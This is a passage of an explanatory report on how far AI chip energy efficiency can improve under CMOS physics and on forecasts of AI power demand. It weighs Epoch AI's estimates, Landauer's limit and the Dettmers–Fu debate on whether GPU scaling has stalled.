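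The energy a transistor uses per switch also depends on voltage, although the formula treats Q_S as a separate quantity. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a state-of-the-art transistor has a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads and uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, at least 30 times the top of the range for Q_S. To reach even 1 attojoule, engineers would have to lower the supply to about 0.125 volts at the same capacitance, or shrink the capacitance 23-fold at 0.6 volts.

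Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the formula because they expect it to be negligible at the limit. The best FinFETs may eventually leak so little that a chip with 80 billion transistors would lose at most 24 microwatts to leakage at 0.1 volts. If the same chip did 10¹⁴ operations per second at 10¹⁶ operations per joule, it would use 10,000 microwatts for switching, at least 400 times as much.

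This argument is weakest at the low voltages where the model is most optimistic. Because of the 60-millivolt limit, a transistor with a 0.1-volt supply can carry only about 46 times as much current when on as when off. If it leaks as little as the paper assumes, it needs about 2 microseconds to move the charge for even the lowest-energy switch in the paper's range. An H100 completes about 4,000 clock cycles in that time. To switch faster, designers would have to accept leakier transistors or a higher voltage. The paper partly addresses this problem. It describes leakage as negligible only if voltages stay high enough, and it cites circuit studies that found the lowest total energy at about 0.2 volts. Stopping at 0.2 volts rather than 0.1 would cut wire energy 9-fold instead of 36-fold.

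### Testing the 200-fold figure

At the geometric midpoint of every range, transistors use 52 attojoules per operation and wires use 55, which gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues also drew values at random from each range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and allowed for unknown correlations between the quantities. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is lower than the midpoint figure because a high value for either transistor or wire energy is enough to raise the total energy per operation. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in each direction.

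(The limits printed for the wire term alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, do not follow from the ranges in the table. Those give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹.)

The paper compares this ceiling with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule by assuming that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. Dividing the 4-bit ceiling by 16 gives a 16-bit ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The paper estimates a 50 percent chance that progress ends before that point.

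Chips on the market do not follow the square rule closely, since halving the precision has usually about doubled their speed. If energy is proportional to the number of bits, the 16-bit ceiling is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ and the room above the H100 is about 830-fold. Rubin's speed rises 4.4-fold from 16 to 8 bits and twofold from 8 to 4, which would put the room at about 380-fold, though the first step probably has more to do with how much silicon Nvidia gave each format than with energy. The square rule fits multiplier circuits but not data movement, so a realistic figure probably lies between 207-fold and 830-fold.

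A comparison at 4 bits needs no conversion. Nvidia specifies 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The central estimate of the ceiling is about 340 times higher. The comparison is imperfect because the site's power includes cooling and networking, which the ceiling ignores, and because real workloads do not reach the specified peak.

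The choice of rule affects the ceiling more than the date when chips would reach it. If AI hardware keeps improving at the 40 percent a year that Epoch AI reports, a 207-fold gain over the H100, released in 2022, would take about 16 years, until 2038. An 830-fold gain would take about 20 years, until 2042.

### Newer and more pessimistic estimates

Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that reliable digital logic needs at least about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, per switching event in practice, which is well within the range that Epoch's researchers used. But they expect digital chips to be much less efficient than Epoch's researchers do. One multiplication and addition involves thousands of switching events plus the wiring between them, and takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone. They conclude that better digital switches cannot by themselves reach their target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation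 (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). The ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule corresponds to 0.2 femtojoules per operation.

Most of this disagreement is about how much energy each switching event must use. Three thousand events use 120 femtojoules at today's 40 attojoules each, but would use only 1.2 femtojoules at 0.4 attojoules each. Mamaluy and colleagues assume transistors will run at roughly their present voltage, while Ho and colleagues allow for the possibility that engineers will find a way to lower it. Supply voltages have fallen only from about 1.1 to 0.7 volts in two decades, so Mamaluy and colleagues' forecast is probably the more reliable one for the next ten years, although their argument does not establish a physical limit.

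Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the floor for CMOS is 0.2 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites them for a floor of about 100 femtojoules, which is a misreading. Rubin's specified peak performance already works out to less than that, at 71 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, including the power for the rest of the site.

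### Landauer's limit and computing beyond CMOS

The Epoch estimate covers only digital chips that represent information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It excludes several technologies that might do better:

- **Analogue computing** represents numbers as continuous quantities. One scheme that Mamaluy and colleagues discuss replaces the thousands of switching events in a multiplication with a few transfers of charge, but it needs transistors designed for different properties.
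- **In-memory computing** does arithmetic where the numbers are stored, which saves the energy of moving them.
- **Optical links** send data as light and avoid charging a wire. A forum post, *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, puts the thermodynamic minimum for moving data at zero and disputes the idea that ordinary wires belong in a separate, irreversible category.
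- **Reversible computing** avoids erasing information, so Landauer's limit does not apply to it.

Ordinary logic erases information. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and the output is not always enough to recover the inputs. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards. If it also charges and discharges its parts slowly (adiabatically), it can recover and reuse most of the energy. Ho and colleagues left this approach out because it would require a substantial redesign of CMOS circuits. The evidence that it works comes from small devices. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026), a simulation study, cites a superconducting 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost about 24 kT per junction. That is below the 100 kT floor for conventional logic, but it does not count the powerful refrigeration that superconducting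 circuits need.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses Landauer's limit to estimate the maximum energy efficiency of irreversible chips. At 300 kelvin, the limit allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it must erase at least 8 bits. Rounding up to 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ FLOP/J it takes as today's level. Forethought attributes about 2 of those orders of magnitude to the current paradigm, using Epoch's 200-fold figure, and describes the work as a rough research note.

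The estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude is too high for ordinary logic. It assumes 10 bit erasures per operation, but a simple 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates, each of which loses information, so a conventional circuit erases far more. Erasing only 10 bits would require a design that is almost entirely reversible inside. Reliable operation also takes more energy per erasure. If each of the 10 erasures uses 100 kT, the limit falls to 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J, or 4.4 orders of magnitude above today's efficiency. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they might need less than 100 kT per erasure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also notes that bit erasures and FLOP are not directly comparable, because one FLOP involves many bit operations.

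### From a limit per joule to a limit on AI

In their summary for Epoch, Ho and colleagues estimated the largest training run that CMOS chips could support. They multiplied the 16-bit efficiency ceiling by 5 × 10²⁰ joules, the world's entire primary energy use in 2021, and got roughly 10³⁵ FLOP in a year, about ten billion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. They concluded that energy efficiency leaves room for much larger runs than today's, and that going past 10³⁵ FLOP would probably take a radical change such as adiabatic computing. With 1 percent of the world's energy, the same chips would reach about 10³³ FLOP.

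*GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI automation, uses the ceiling to cap all computation on Earth. It assumes that computing could use 1 percent of the energy the planet radiates in a year, or 100 times what humanity now consumes, and arrives at a cap of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. Its estimates range from 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹, and most of that spread comes from the assumed energy supply, not from the chips. The cap counts 4-bit operations, whereas the 10³⁵ figure counts 16-bit ones, so the two would differ by a factor of 16 even with the same energy supply.

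The ceiling also limits how cheap computation can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimated that running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If hardware became almost free, electricity would be the main cost. A dollar buys 36 million joules at that rate, enough for about 10²² operations at the 16-bit ceiling or 1.7 × 10²³ at the 4-bit ceiling. Cotra's price curve levels off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, so if the central estimate of the ceiling is right, reaching that level would require cheaper electricity or a technology other than CMOS.

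## Forecasts of power demand, and the dispute over how long AI compute can grow

If the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling is right, AI chips can keep getting more efficient for more than a decade. Forecasts up to 2030 depend more on how fast efficiency improves than on the ceiling, because the rate of improvement determines how much extra electricity each increase in computation will take.

### How fast AI chips have improved

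*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an Epoch AI overview updated in November, gives two inconsistent figures for the energy efficiency of leading chips: a gain of roughly 40 percent a year, and a doubling about every 2.7 years. At 40 percent a year, efficiency doubles in 2.1 years and grows 29-fold over a decade. Doubling every 2.7 years means a gain of only 29 percent a year, or 13-fold over a decade.

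The 40 percent figure comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers leading GPUs and TPUs and gives its examples in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The 2.7-year figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), although Epoch does not identify the data behind it in the 2026 overview. In 2023, Epoch's researchers measured 32-bit speed per watt, excluding matrix units, and found that it doubled every 2.7 years for the 1,948 GPUs in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's dataset and every 3.0 years for 43 chips common in machine learning.

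Recent chips fit the slower figure if precision stays the same. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32 percent a year. Comparing whole sites gives a similar result at 16 bits. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that an H100 needs 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, while Nvidia's planned 100-megawatt Rubin site works out to 2,500 watts per GPU. On those figures, Rubin does a little under three times as much 16-bit computation per watt as the H100, a gain of about 29 percent a year over four years. At 8 bits it does six times as much, a gain of 57 percent a year. A figure of 40 percent is therefore reasonable for a developer who gets some benefit from lower precision, but too high for one who doesn't.

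A single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Epoch finds that the watts bought with each dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per dollar, which doubles about every 2.5 years, has improved at about the same rate as computation per watt. AI's electricity use therefore grows roughly in line with spending on chips. (This too fits the 2.7-year figure better. With efficiency rising 40 percent a year, watts per dollar would fall by about 6 percent a year.)

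Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found faster growth in a narrower set of chips. They studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the mid-2000s to 2025, and analysed the fastest GPUs of each year separately from the full range. They also counted matrix units together with ordinary arithmetic units, so the arrival of matrix units in 2017 appears as growth within one series.

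| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Doubling time in years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 1.43 | 62% |
| Speed, 32-bit | 1.67 | 51% |
| Speed, 64-bit | 2.05 to 3.79 | 20 to 40% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | 23% |
| Release price | 5.03 | 15% |
| Power | 15 | 5% |

Dividing speed by power suggests that 16-bit efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years. This figure is rough because power rose almost twice as fast among the best GPUs as across the full range. Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid the common exaggeration of comparing 4-bit operations on new chips with 16-bit operations on old ones. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, makes that comparison and so gives nearly double their rate of progress.

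They contrast this with the heyday of Dennard scaling, when, they write, CPUs improved without the rise in energy use and price that has come with better GPUs. Nvidia's B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the top server CPUs of 2025 and costs almost five times as much. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because the power density of CPUs also rose about thirtyfold before the early 2000s. And 5 percent a year is far less than 62 percent. AI's electricity demand has grown mainly because companies install many more chips.

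### Epoch's forecast of 6 gigawatts

In 2024, Epoch forecast how large a training run could be in 2030, given limits on power, chip production, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays between training steps). It found that power was the limit most likely to be reached first, followed by chip production.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, and at 1,700 watts each they needed 27 megawatts. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would bring the largest run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, or 5,000 times as much as Llama. Epoch expected three changes to hold down the power:

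- **More efficient chips**, by a factor of 4. This assumes growth of 28 percent a year, well below the 40 percent that Epoch published two months later.
- **8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit**, by a factor of 2.
- **Longer training runs**, by a factor of 3. Runs had been getting 20 percent longer each year. A longer run spreads its energy use over more time but doesn't reduce the total.

Together these make a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

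Epoch thought single campuses of 2 to 5 gigawatts were feasible by 2030. A company could get more power by spreading a training run over several sites. If total US data-centre capacity grew 15 percent a year, from 40 to 90 gigawatts, and other uses took 60 gigawatts, AI would have 30. The best-placed company might hold a third of that and put 80 percent of its share into one run, which would give the run 8 gigawatts. Epoch widened this to a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts to allow for uncertainty.

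### The same forecast under ideal Dennard scaling

Epoch based its forecast on the measured efficiency trend and did not estimate what would have happened if voltages had kept falling. The following calculation, which is not Epoch's, is a simple illustration of that case. Ideal scaling cuts the energy per switching event by a factor of about 2.7 in each generation, so three two-year generations would cut it about 20-fold between 2024 and 2030. Replacing Epoch's efficiency factor of 4 with 20 gives 5,000 ÷ (20 × 2 × 3), or 42 times Llama's power, which is about 1.1 gigawatts.

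| Assumption about chip efficiency, 2024 to 2030 | Gain | Power for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking at fixed voltage, a generation every two years | 2.7 | 8.3 GW |
| Epoch's forecast, 28 percent a year | 4 | 5.7 GW |
| Rahman's trend, 40 percent a year | 7.5 | 3.0 GW |
| Ideal Dennard scaling, a generation every three years | 7.5 | 3.0 GW |
| Ideal Dennard scaling, a generation every two years | 20 | 1.1 GW |

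Two rows are identical because Rahman's leading chips improved as fast as Dennard scaling would have improved them at the slow pace of three years per generation. Ideal scaling improves efficiency by κ³ per generation, which at that pace is a factor of κ, or 1.4, each year. Specialised designs made up for the missing voltage cuts. If voltages had kept falling, designers could still have had at least some of the energy savings from specialisation, so 1.1 gigawatts may be too high for the counterfactual.

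The gap between 1.1 and 5.7 gigawatts, about a factor of five, is large for anyone who has to build the power plants. But with training compute growing fourfold a year, it is only about 14 months of growth.

### The record since 2024

Power supply has grown faster than the 2024 forecast assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, as much as was forecast for AI in the United States alone in 2030. A large share of that capacity is in the United States. Chip sales suggest a similar total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Chips account for about 40 percent of an AI data centre's power, so complete sites would need more than 25 gigawatts.

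Peak efficiency is also ahead of the forecast. Epoch allowed for an eightfold gain by 2030 from better chips and 8-bit numbers combined. By the same whole-site comparison, Rubin at 8 bits already delivers about 12 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at 16 bits. These figures use peak speeds, and real training runs achieve only part of them.

Single sites are still well short of 6 gigawatts. The record for power at one AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects the first phase of a 1.7-gigawatt Meta site in early 2028. If the record kept doubling at the same rate from there, it would reach 6 gigawatts in the second half of 2029. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than power, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The two trends imply that computation per watt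 at record sites rises about 43 percent a year, close to Rahman's figure.

Individual training runs, however, seem to have grown more slowly than expected. Fourfold growth a year from Llama would have brought the largest runs to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026, but Ostrovsky gives a round figure of 10²⁶ for recent ones. Much of the new hardware does other work. AI companies use many times more compute on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs, and also have to serve about a billion users.

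The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin chips appear in Nvidia's sales. With energy efficiency rising 29 to 40 percent a year, the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows 80 to 90 percent a year. Even under ideal Dennard scaling, with a new generation every two years, it would grow about 50 percent a year.

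Forecasters disagree about how long this can last. The International Energy Agency, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, even though the energy per AI task is falling at a rate it calls unprecedented in energy history. Tripling 30 gigawatts would bring the worldwide total to about 90 gigawatts. Ostrovsky thinks US AI data centres alone could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Both figures imply that growth will slow, because 30 gigawatts doubling every year would reach almost 1,000 by the end of 2030, about twice the average output of all US power stations in 2023.

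### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for work on low-precision AI, expects growth to end much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that computation is running into physical limits that will keep AI from reaching artificial general intelligence, the ability to do everything humans can. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but data still has to travel across the chip, so memory takes up a growing share of the cost. He says GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and have since improved only through features that each give a one-time gain, such as 16-bit arithmetic, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor), and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

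Dettmers argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply much of that growth at little extra cost, but developers now have to pay for it. In December 2025, he predicted that scaling would last one or perhaps two more years.

The claim about 2018 does not fit Epoch's finding that performance per dollar kept doubling about every 2.5 years, a trend that Nvidia's Blackwell chips continued. The features on Dettmers' list cannot explain all of the improvement. The H100 already had matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and 8-bit arithmetic in 2022, yet Rubin does almost three times as much 16-bit work per joule. A year after his essay, the growth in new computing capacity shows no clear break, although his longer deadline runs to the end of 2027.

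His argument about precision is stronger. Epoch's November overview concludes that number formats have "little or no room to shrink further". Rubin is almost nine times faster at 4 bits than at 16, and no later chip can repeat that gain. Efficiency may therefore grow by closer to 29 percent a year than 57. Dettmers is also right that most growth in capacity now comes from higher spending. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar improves by 32 percent, spending has to rise about 90 percent a year. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure went from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

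Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and that running the finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Better software could recover some of the unused speed, and training in 4-bit arithmetic would also help. Fu also points out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they showed little of what the newest clusters could do.

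Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent would increase useful compute fivefold, but no real training run reaches 100 percent. Epoch's 2023 study cites a range of 20 to 70 percent. Going from 20 to 70 percent would give a factor of 3.5, equal to about 16 months of growth at the current rate of 2.5-fold a year. It would save less electricity than time, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. Fu has found another gain that is valuable but that developers can make only once.

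Low utilisation also supports part of Dettmers' case. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply that the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth doubles about every two and a half years, so supplying the arithmetic units with data gets steadily harder. When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast (*The End of GPU Scaling?*, 2026), Dettmers stressed data movement and Fu stressed unused capacity. They were largely describing the same problem, but they differ on how much of it software can fix.

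Evidence from 2026 favours Fu for the near term. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of this gain may come from the rack-level improvements that Dettmers expected to last until 2026 or 2027, so the evidence doesn't settle what happens after that.

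Dettmers starts from the resources needed to move data and a list of used-up features, and Fu starts from the gap between peak and actual speed. Neither side bases its argument on Dennard scaling.

### Whether electricity is the tightest limit

In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Maryam Cope argues that without the falling voltages that came with Dennard scaling, AI capability depends on available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, including memory, networks and software. She calls this "Watt's Law" and proposes measuring progress in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per joule.

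Cope concludes that "power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how quickly companies can deploy AI computing. As evidence, she cites ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the smallest transistors, which told investors in 2024 that energy use could cap training. ASML has an interest in that message because it sells the equipment for making more efficient chips. Cope recommends faster grid connections and an emergency federal task force on power for AI.

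The physics in this argument correctly shows that more computation needs more power, but not that power is the tightest limit. That depends on the supply of everything else, and chips have been scarce too. Epoch considers high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and most leaders of major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy.

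Epoch's researchers disagreed in December 2025, arguing in a newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky gives the reasons in more detail. Energy is cheap relative to chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. They can install gas turbines, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, all at times of peak demand, the existing US grid could free up 76 gigawatts, although operators have yet to solve the technical problems.

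The cost argument still holds when the power used by supporting equipment is included. An H100 and its supporting equipment, drawing 1,700 watts for five years, would use about $7,400 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity would cost $22,000 at three times that price, still less than the chip. But Ostrovsky acknowledges that grid connections have held companies back, which is why they turned to gas turbines on their own sites. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 out of more than 9 planned for 2029.

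So far the evidence supports Epoch's view that power supply can keep up and CSIS's view of how much effort that takes. Total AI capacity reached 30 gigawatts despite the queues for grid connections. Keeping up will be harder over the next few years, because Ostrovsky expects a single frontier training run to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the 7-gigawatt capacity of the largest US power plant. Epoch has outlined how a developer could split such a run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.
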